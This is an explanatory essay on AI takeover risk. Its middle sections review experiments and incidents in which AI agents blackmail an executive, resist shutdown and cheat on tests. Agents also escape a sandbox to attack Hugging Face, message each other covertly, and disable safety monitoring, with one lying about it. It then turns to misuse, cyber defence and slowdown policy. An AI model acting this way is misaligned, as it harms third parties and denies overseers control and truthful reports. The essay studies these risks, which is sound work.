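*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing the practical ability to shape important aims, challenge decisions and change the rules for AI, with no realistic means of ever recovering it. More automation alone does not meet this definition. A town that uses AI to decide who receives benefits is still in control if claimants can appeal to someone who can overturn a decision and the council can drop the system. If nobody on the staff knows how to process claims any more, dropping the system becomes much harder, but the town could still train people to process them.

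Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from these resources but have very different governments, so a shift towards taxing AI companies would be a reason to look more closely but wouldn't prove that citizens had lost control.

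It would be more worrying if governments that relied on AI companies also began to restrict elections or the right to appeal against automated decisions. Another sign would be an army or police force that could carry out large operations with very few people. Repeated failure to pass or enforce AI laws that most voters wanted would fit the argument, though ordinary lobbying can cause that too.

By economic measures, the process has hardly begun. Studies have found no large loss of jobs across a whole economy, and labour's share of US income began falling long before today's AI. Governments and armies still depend on huge numbers of people, and governments can still overrule AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension is good evidence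 of a government's power over a company, but it isn't evidence about citizens' power over their government.

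## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems show?

Today's AI systems sometimes cheat at their tasks, give false accounts of what they did and break into computers that nobody authorised them to enter. This is strong evidence that training can produce systems that act against their developers' wishes, but much weaker evidence that AI will take control from people. In the best-documented cases, the systems were trying to complete an assigned test, and the damage was limited.

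### Blackmail, shutdown and impossible tests

Researchers often look for dangerous behaviour by inventing a situation in which misbehaving would help a model reach its goal. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of the email at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

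In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research tested whether models would let people switch them off. They gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Several models disabled the shutdown so that they could carry on, up to 97% of the time in one set-up. Some did so even when told not to interfere.

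Cheating is easier to measure when honest success is impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions, and a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on one version of the tasks. On another version, its cheating fell from about half of the tasks to about a tenth when the researchers let models stop and ask for human help.

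In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

### Do the experiments provoke the behaviour?

Some of the strongest criticism comes from researchers at AISI itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. It criticises many AI studies for lacking a proper comparison condition and for describing results in words such as "pretend", which assume the motive the experiment was supposed to establish.

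The blackmail experiment invites a similar complaint, because real inboxes rarely contain a threat and the perfect means of stopping it a few messages apart. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left the models few good options, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

Contrived scenarios can also make models behave better than they otherwise would. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. This gap is hard to explain if the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, although the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes is an imperfect guide to how it reaches a decision.

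Criticism of the shutdown experiment has held up better. Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) suspected that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* they reran the test with a sentence that gave the shutdown priority over the task, and the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that wording made a large difference, though in their tests explicit instructions did not stop every model from resisting.

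These experiments show that training a model to be helpful does not rule out harmful behaviour. The 96% figure measures behaviour in a situation designed to encourage blackmail, so it is not a reason to expect blackmail in an ordinary office. The rerun of the shutdown test is evidence that these particular models had no general drive to survive. A model that ignores an off switch because its instructions are unclear is still dangerous, but clearer instructions can reduce the danger.

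### The attack on Hugging Face

By mid-2026, AI agents had broken rules outside invented scenarios. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had turned off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the rest of OpenAI's systems. They got out and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems, then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research model did most of this.

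In May, before the attack, agents began leaving messages for one another through an internal system meant for something else, and in early July they caused an outage in it. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that draws on METR's investigation, counts 1,206 agents that were involved in some way. Records contain evidence that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At least 20 considered in writing whether they should take part in this or other cheating, and three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

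Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several causes, among them reward hacking and difficult tasks without a "safe exit". The scoring rule that DeepSeek published makes it easy to see how the two could combine. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task that it cannot solve honestly. Fifteen attempts fail and earn 0, and one fools the checker and earns 1. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the cheating attempt gets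 a score of

$$\frac{1-0.0625}{0.242} \approx +3.9$$

and each honest failure gets about −0.26. The algorithm then makes text like the cheating attempt more probable. If an honest report that the task was impossible also earned a reward, the difference would shrink or disappear. This fits the result from *ImpossibleBench*, where a way to ask for help cut cheating sharply, though OpenAI's own training may differ in its details.

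The argument that AI could escape human control assumes only that a capable system keeps pursuing an aim past the limits people set, as the agents in the Hugging Face hack did. It doesn't require rebellion or malice, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, is right that nothing suggests either. He thinks the headlines about a "rogue" agent were wrong and that the agent simply cheated. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

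### Claude's incidents, and what Anthropic first said about them

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases. In each, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A later search of 481 million found no others as severe.

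Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to attack anyone, so the four incidents among them don't show how often it would attack if it could. A test by AISI gives a better idea. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't apply to the versions that customers use.

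AISI's result also undermines Anthropic's first explanation. In a letter to Congress, the company attributed its incidents to the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later backed away from this explanation. A faulty connection can explain how Claude reached the internet, but not why it did harm there. In AISI's test, moreover, nobody had connected it by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) more convincingly attributes the incidents to poor operational security combined with two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

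### The Medicare breach and the weakened monitoring

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

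The delay is at least as worrying as the breach, because a government that learns of the incident three months late cannot check how much harm the agent did or protect anyone affected.

Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 come closer to what people fear from a loss of control. Agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

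If the benign reading is right, the agents removed the monitoring because it was in the way of their work, much as a person might prop open a fire door. That is less alarming than a plan to escape supervision, but in both cases the supervisors have no monitoring until it is restored. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, since lying helps finish a task only if the agent needs to avoid correction. Two cases are too few to tell how common this behaviour is.

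The incidents show that AI agents will sometimes attack a real organisation without instructions. They are also a reason to be less confident that developers can contain their own systems. They give some support to people who already expected a loss of control, but there is no sign in them that an agent gathered money or computing power for a purpose of its own.

### Why some models cheat eighty times as often as others

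Some models cheat much less often than others. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

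| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also lists models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. Small differences near the top mean little, because the average covers only 25 scenarios and a model that always cheated in one and never in the rest would score 4%.

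Two of the strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least, so cheating is not an unavoidable result of making models more capable. Rates vary widely even among Google's models, from 8% to 63%. Developers can evidently reduce reward hacking, and some have done much more than others.

It is less clear what developers have fixed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or merely taught it to do well on alignment tests. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but a model might still recognise the general style of a test.

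In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against deception. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

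Even if the real rate of cheating is 0.8%, ten million agent tasks a day would produce about 80,000 cases. Nearly all would be trivial, but some would occur in tasks on which a lot depends.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has made the most direct judgment on whether current models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The previous report rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that severe misalignment in every situation is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe caused by narrower kinds of misalignment.

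METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right about the risk. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

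Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

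METR had previously accepted Anthropic's conclusion without accepting its evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the company's earlier models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied partly on its own tests. Anthropic had cited a staff survey that METR thought too small and crude to support much, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR's verdict gives independent support for the view that the models of summer 2026 were not about to cause a catastrophe, but little support for the same view about the models of 2028. Limited capability is the least durable of the possible reasons for safety, since METR's measurements show capability growing very fast.

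Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose September warning was about superintelligence, made the same distinction before the incidents. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most language models of the time "pretty well aligned". Anthropic concedes in its report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

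### From small failures to a catastrophe

For any of these failures to become a permanent loss of control, the agents would have to pursue an aim that outlasts a single task, do so without anyone noticing, and have enough power to prevent people from switching them off. However common such failures are, they would not add up to a takeover without a common plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a test, and OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for released products would have flagged what they did.

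That comparison is less comforting for AI than for people, because copies of a model have identical weights. If training gives one copy a dangerous tendency, all of them have it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages.

Experiments also suggest that minor cheating can lead to worse behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of runs. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned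 to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. One interpretation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. So small failures can spread into larger ones, but whether they do depends on details of training, which developers can change if they notice the problem in time.

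The incidents are consistent with Carlsmith's hope that dangerous systems will fail early and visibly enough for people to respond. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their reinforcement learning afterwards to improve safety. But a system that successfully concealed its behaviour would not appear in these reports, and Anthropic missed an incident in its first search even though Claude wasn't known to be hiding anything.

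A rough calculation shows how far this evidence should shift an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose the incidents of 2026 were 1.5 times as likely in a world where AI eventually takes control as in one where it doesn't. The ratio shouldn't be much larger, because ordinary reward hacking would produce such incidents in both worlds. Someone who had put the chance of a takeover at 5% should then raise it to about 7%, and someone who had put it at 90% should raise it to about 93%. If the low cheating rates of the newest models are 1.5 times as likely in the world where AI doesn't take control, the two effects cancel and the estimates return to 5% and 90%.

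## Would slow adoption and ordinary defences prevent a catastrophe?

Slow adoption and ordinary defences would probably keep most misuse of AI from becoming a catastrophe, but they can't be relied on to prevent the worst cases. Slow adoption gives workers and institutions time to adjust. It does much less to stop attackers, who can use a new model the day it is released while their victims still run ten-year-old software.

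### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a manageable transition in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, and they think people can keep AI under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

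They separate stages that happen at different speeds. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption comes last, and Narayanan divides it further in slides of the same title. Individuals first use the product for simple jobs, and people later change how they work to suit it. Better test scores show progress only in invention. A hospital could buy an AI system in a week and still need years to test it on its own patients, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

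Factories took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove the machines through belts, so the machines had to stand close to the shaft. From the 1880s, owners began to replace the steam engine with a large electric motor, but they kept the shafts and gained little. The big improvements came around the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the production steps. These changes also required new buildings and new ways of managing people.

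Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing many parts of society to absorb harm and recover from it. They doubt that anyone can build a model that is impossible to misuse, because harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be advertising or fraud, depending on who sends it and why. They would therefore put more effort into defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and software updates, and less into restricting who may build AI.

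They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities for the alternatives. Someone could agree that this future is the most likely and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, as many researchers in the large surveys did.

### Later revisions and the main replies

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They found it strange that interest in their earlier essay had surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, since a view about what happens over decades should not depend on one product.

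The more important revision came in July 2026, when Narayanan (2026), in a machine-learning conference keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. In a note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he predicts that AI will take over any task that people can specify well, leaving people the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He thinks this work also keeps people in control, and that control could break down under "full" self-improvement, with no people involved. He would regulate such self-improvement before anything else.

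This makes the original claim conditional. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a sudden take-off and saw no need to plan for one. But if AI remains normal only until it can improve itself without people, their argument isn't a reason to dismiss the danger of self-improvement.

Their main opponents expect that point to come soon. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a group of forecasters predicted that AI would enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, producing systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer apply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the group's forecast forward to an earlier date in November. All of them now think that, without a deliberate slowdown, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team will probably arrive in 2027. They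 rely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and the speed-up could level off, but the estimate is still early evidence of the feedback that could end the normal period.

A second objection, from the blog post *ai is not normal technology*, is that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because anything that keeps doubling looks gradual early on. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about speed and scale, so a person can agree that AI will automate most AI research and still doubt that it will transform the rest of the world soon afterwards.

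### Adoption has been wide but shallow

OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. The 2026 figure is about one in seven people alive, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. By comparison, electricity took about four decades to reach half of American homes after the country's first power stations opened.

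The comparison favours AI, because its users already had phones and the internet, while electricity needed new wires to every house. Counting users also doesn't measure how much they rely on AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. By the end of 2025, according to figures Todd collected, people still used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks.

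Programming is the best test of what happens when adoption goes further. Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and teams. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether its users are better off. These companies and teams resemble a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. This also fits the employment studies, which found no large job losses across a whole economy.

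So the claim that adoption will be slow is fairly well supported for most of the economy. It is wrong for companies like Anthropic, where AI took over about a quarter of research and development within months. If the danger starts there, slow reorganisation at banks and hospitals will do little to prevent it.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Computer security is a good test of resilience because the same AI can help both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding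 them was unclear. This slightly favours attackers, who can exploit publicly known flaws that many owners have not repaired.

On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected defenders therefore had a head start of about two months. But other developers do not have to adopt these safeguards. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and anyone can download some of those models and run them without a company's supervision.

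A simple model shows why better AI for everyone could help either side. Suppose a program contains 20 flaws. Defenders search first and repair every flaw they find, then an attacker searches with an equally good AI. If each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $f$, the chance that the attacker finds at least one that the defenders missed is

$$1-\big(1-f(1-f)\big)^{20}$$

| Chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds a way in |
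|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |

Better tools help attackers at first, because each side finds many flaws that the other misses, but eventually they help defenders, who leave attackers almost no flaws to find. Defenders do better still if both sides use similar models, which would tend to find the same flaws.

The last row assumes that everyone installs the repairs. If a machine's owner never installs them, an attacker who finds 99% of flaws is almost certain to get in. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will make well-maintained software safer, it could make neglected software much more dangerous. Hospitals, small firms and local governments run a lot of neglected software.

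### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A flaw in the mathematics of encryption affects every system that relies on it, whereas an update can repair a flaw in a single program. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement, the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They do not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

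On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat from the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the flaws "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if, for example, only a few well-equipped attackers can currently exploit the flaws.

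In one respect this is the best example so far of resilience. The US standards agency, NIST, had already issued replacement methods because quantum computers may one day break today's encryption. The replacements use different mathematics, and the companies report that the new weaknesses do not affect them, so a defence prepared for quantum computers was ready for this threat too. The companies also told the government about the weaknesses before they told the public.

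But a replacement only helps once organisations switch to it, so slow adoption prolongs the danger here, although it protects society from abrupt change in other areas. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, and have moved the date to the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer. Anyone who has already copied encrypted messages may also be able to read them later, and no upgrade can protect those copies.

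Secrecy can't be relied on for long either. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they point out that there are laboratories outside the United States too. The replacements may not be permanent, since several depend on the mathematics of lattices, and an Anthropic model found a new, unrelated attack on lattice cryptography in November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this attack does not break the US standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

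### Does AI help novices in biology?

An outbreak of disease is harder to contain than a computer attack, because vaccinating people takes much longer than updating software. The main fear about misuse is that AI could give untrained people abilities that used to take years to learn.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times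 as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert results were available.

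These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's performance on tests takes time to translate into real-world ability, since laboratory work also requires practical skill. They offer limited reassurance about late 2026 because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. The trial also averaged results across beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained scientist, and a catastrophe would require only one capable group.

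Many defences work whether or not AI was involved. Suppliers can check their customers, doctors can report unusual illnesses early, and governments can keep the capacity to make vaccines. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but testing it and producing enough for everyone would still take time.

### What separates a large disaster from the end of civilisation?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be one of the costliest disasters in history. But $500 billion of damage would be less than half a percent of the world's annual economic output, which is more than $100 trillion.

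Civilisation has also survived enormous loss of life. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, but towns, courts and universities carried on. To end civilisation, a disaster would have to reach nearly everywhere and also prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

A computer attack could reach almost every country, but people can disconnect machines and restore them from backups. The greatest danger would be a power cut lasting months, because cities need electricity to supply water and food. A disease can spread to places that no computer network reaches, but it can't deliberately work around a quarantine. An AI system that anticipated each countermeasure would be much harder to recover from. People misusing AI is therefore a more plausible route to a very large disaster than to extinction, unless the misuse also leads to a loss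 of control over it.

That conclusion depends on ordinary defences remaining about as strong as they are today. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent barriers, each of which stops 80% of attempts. About one attempt in 3,000 succeeds. If AI helps attackers with every step, so that each barrier stops only 50%, about one in 32 succeeds, which makes the attack almost a hundred times as likely to work. Most earlier technologies helped attackers with one or two steps, but a general system could help with all of them and could also make attempts more frequent. Defences would have to improve at every step to keep up.

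### Can developers slow down?

Developers could give defenders more time by building more slowly. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have had little point, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks of strong models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

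On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors might have preferred to hear that it was moving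 quickly.

Forecasters expect these measures to cause only a short delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Median or modelled delay |
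|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
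| 60- to 90-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay has little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. A waiting period also has a limited effect, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures come from one model of AI progress, and Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. Still, 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

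Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This doesn't contradict the forecasters, because Anthropic may give up a large part of its lead while the world gains a few days. A company that slows down alone bears nearly the full disadvantage of doing so but achieves only a small part of the benefit.

Some people doubt that Anthropic is giving up much by pausing pretraining. In a discussion of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had just finished training one set of models and would have turned to other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, who could check this more reliably.

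Amodei rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter in the same discussion put illustrative numbers on this reasoning. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But the bet changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Anthropic should then stop if it thinks the chance of setting one off is above about 57%, because

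$$0.57 \times 95\% + 0.43 \times 60\% \approx 80\%$$

Hardly anyone thinks one company's example is that persuasive. A negotiated agreement, or a law that bound every US company, would not depend on example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's attempt to stay in front makes its rivals race harder, a harm that the commenter's numbers leave out.

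Those rivals are less certain to refuse to slow down than the argument assumes. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Karpf doesn't think the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning. Until someone can check whether companies have complied, a chief executive can endorse the proposal without slowing down.

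China is a harder problem for any American slowdown. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which he considers impossible without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. The AI Futures Project's full plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, while keeping chip export controls, but he has more confidence in what American companies and lawmakers can do by themselves. If his figures are right and the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, American companies could not slow down by a year or two without losing that lead, unless China also slowed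 down or the export controls held it back.
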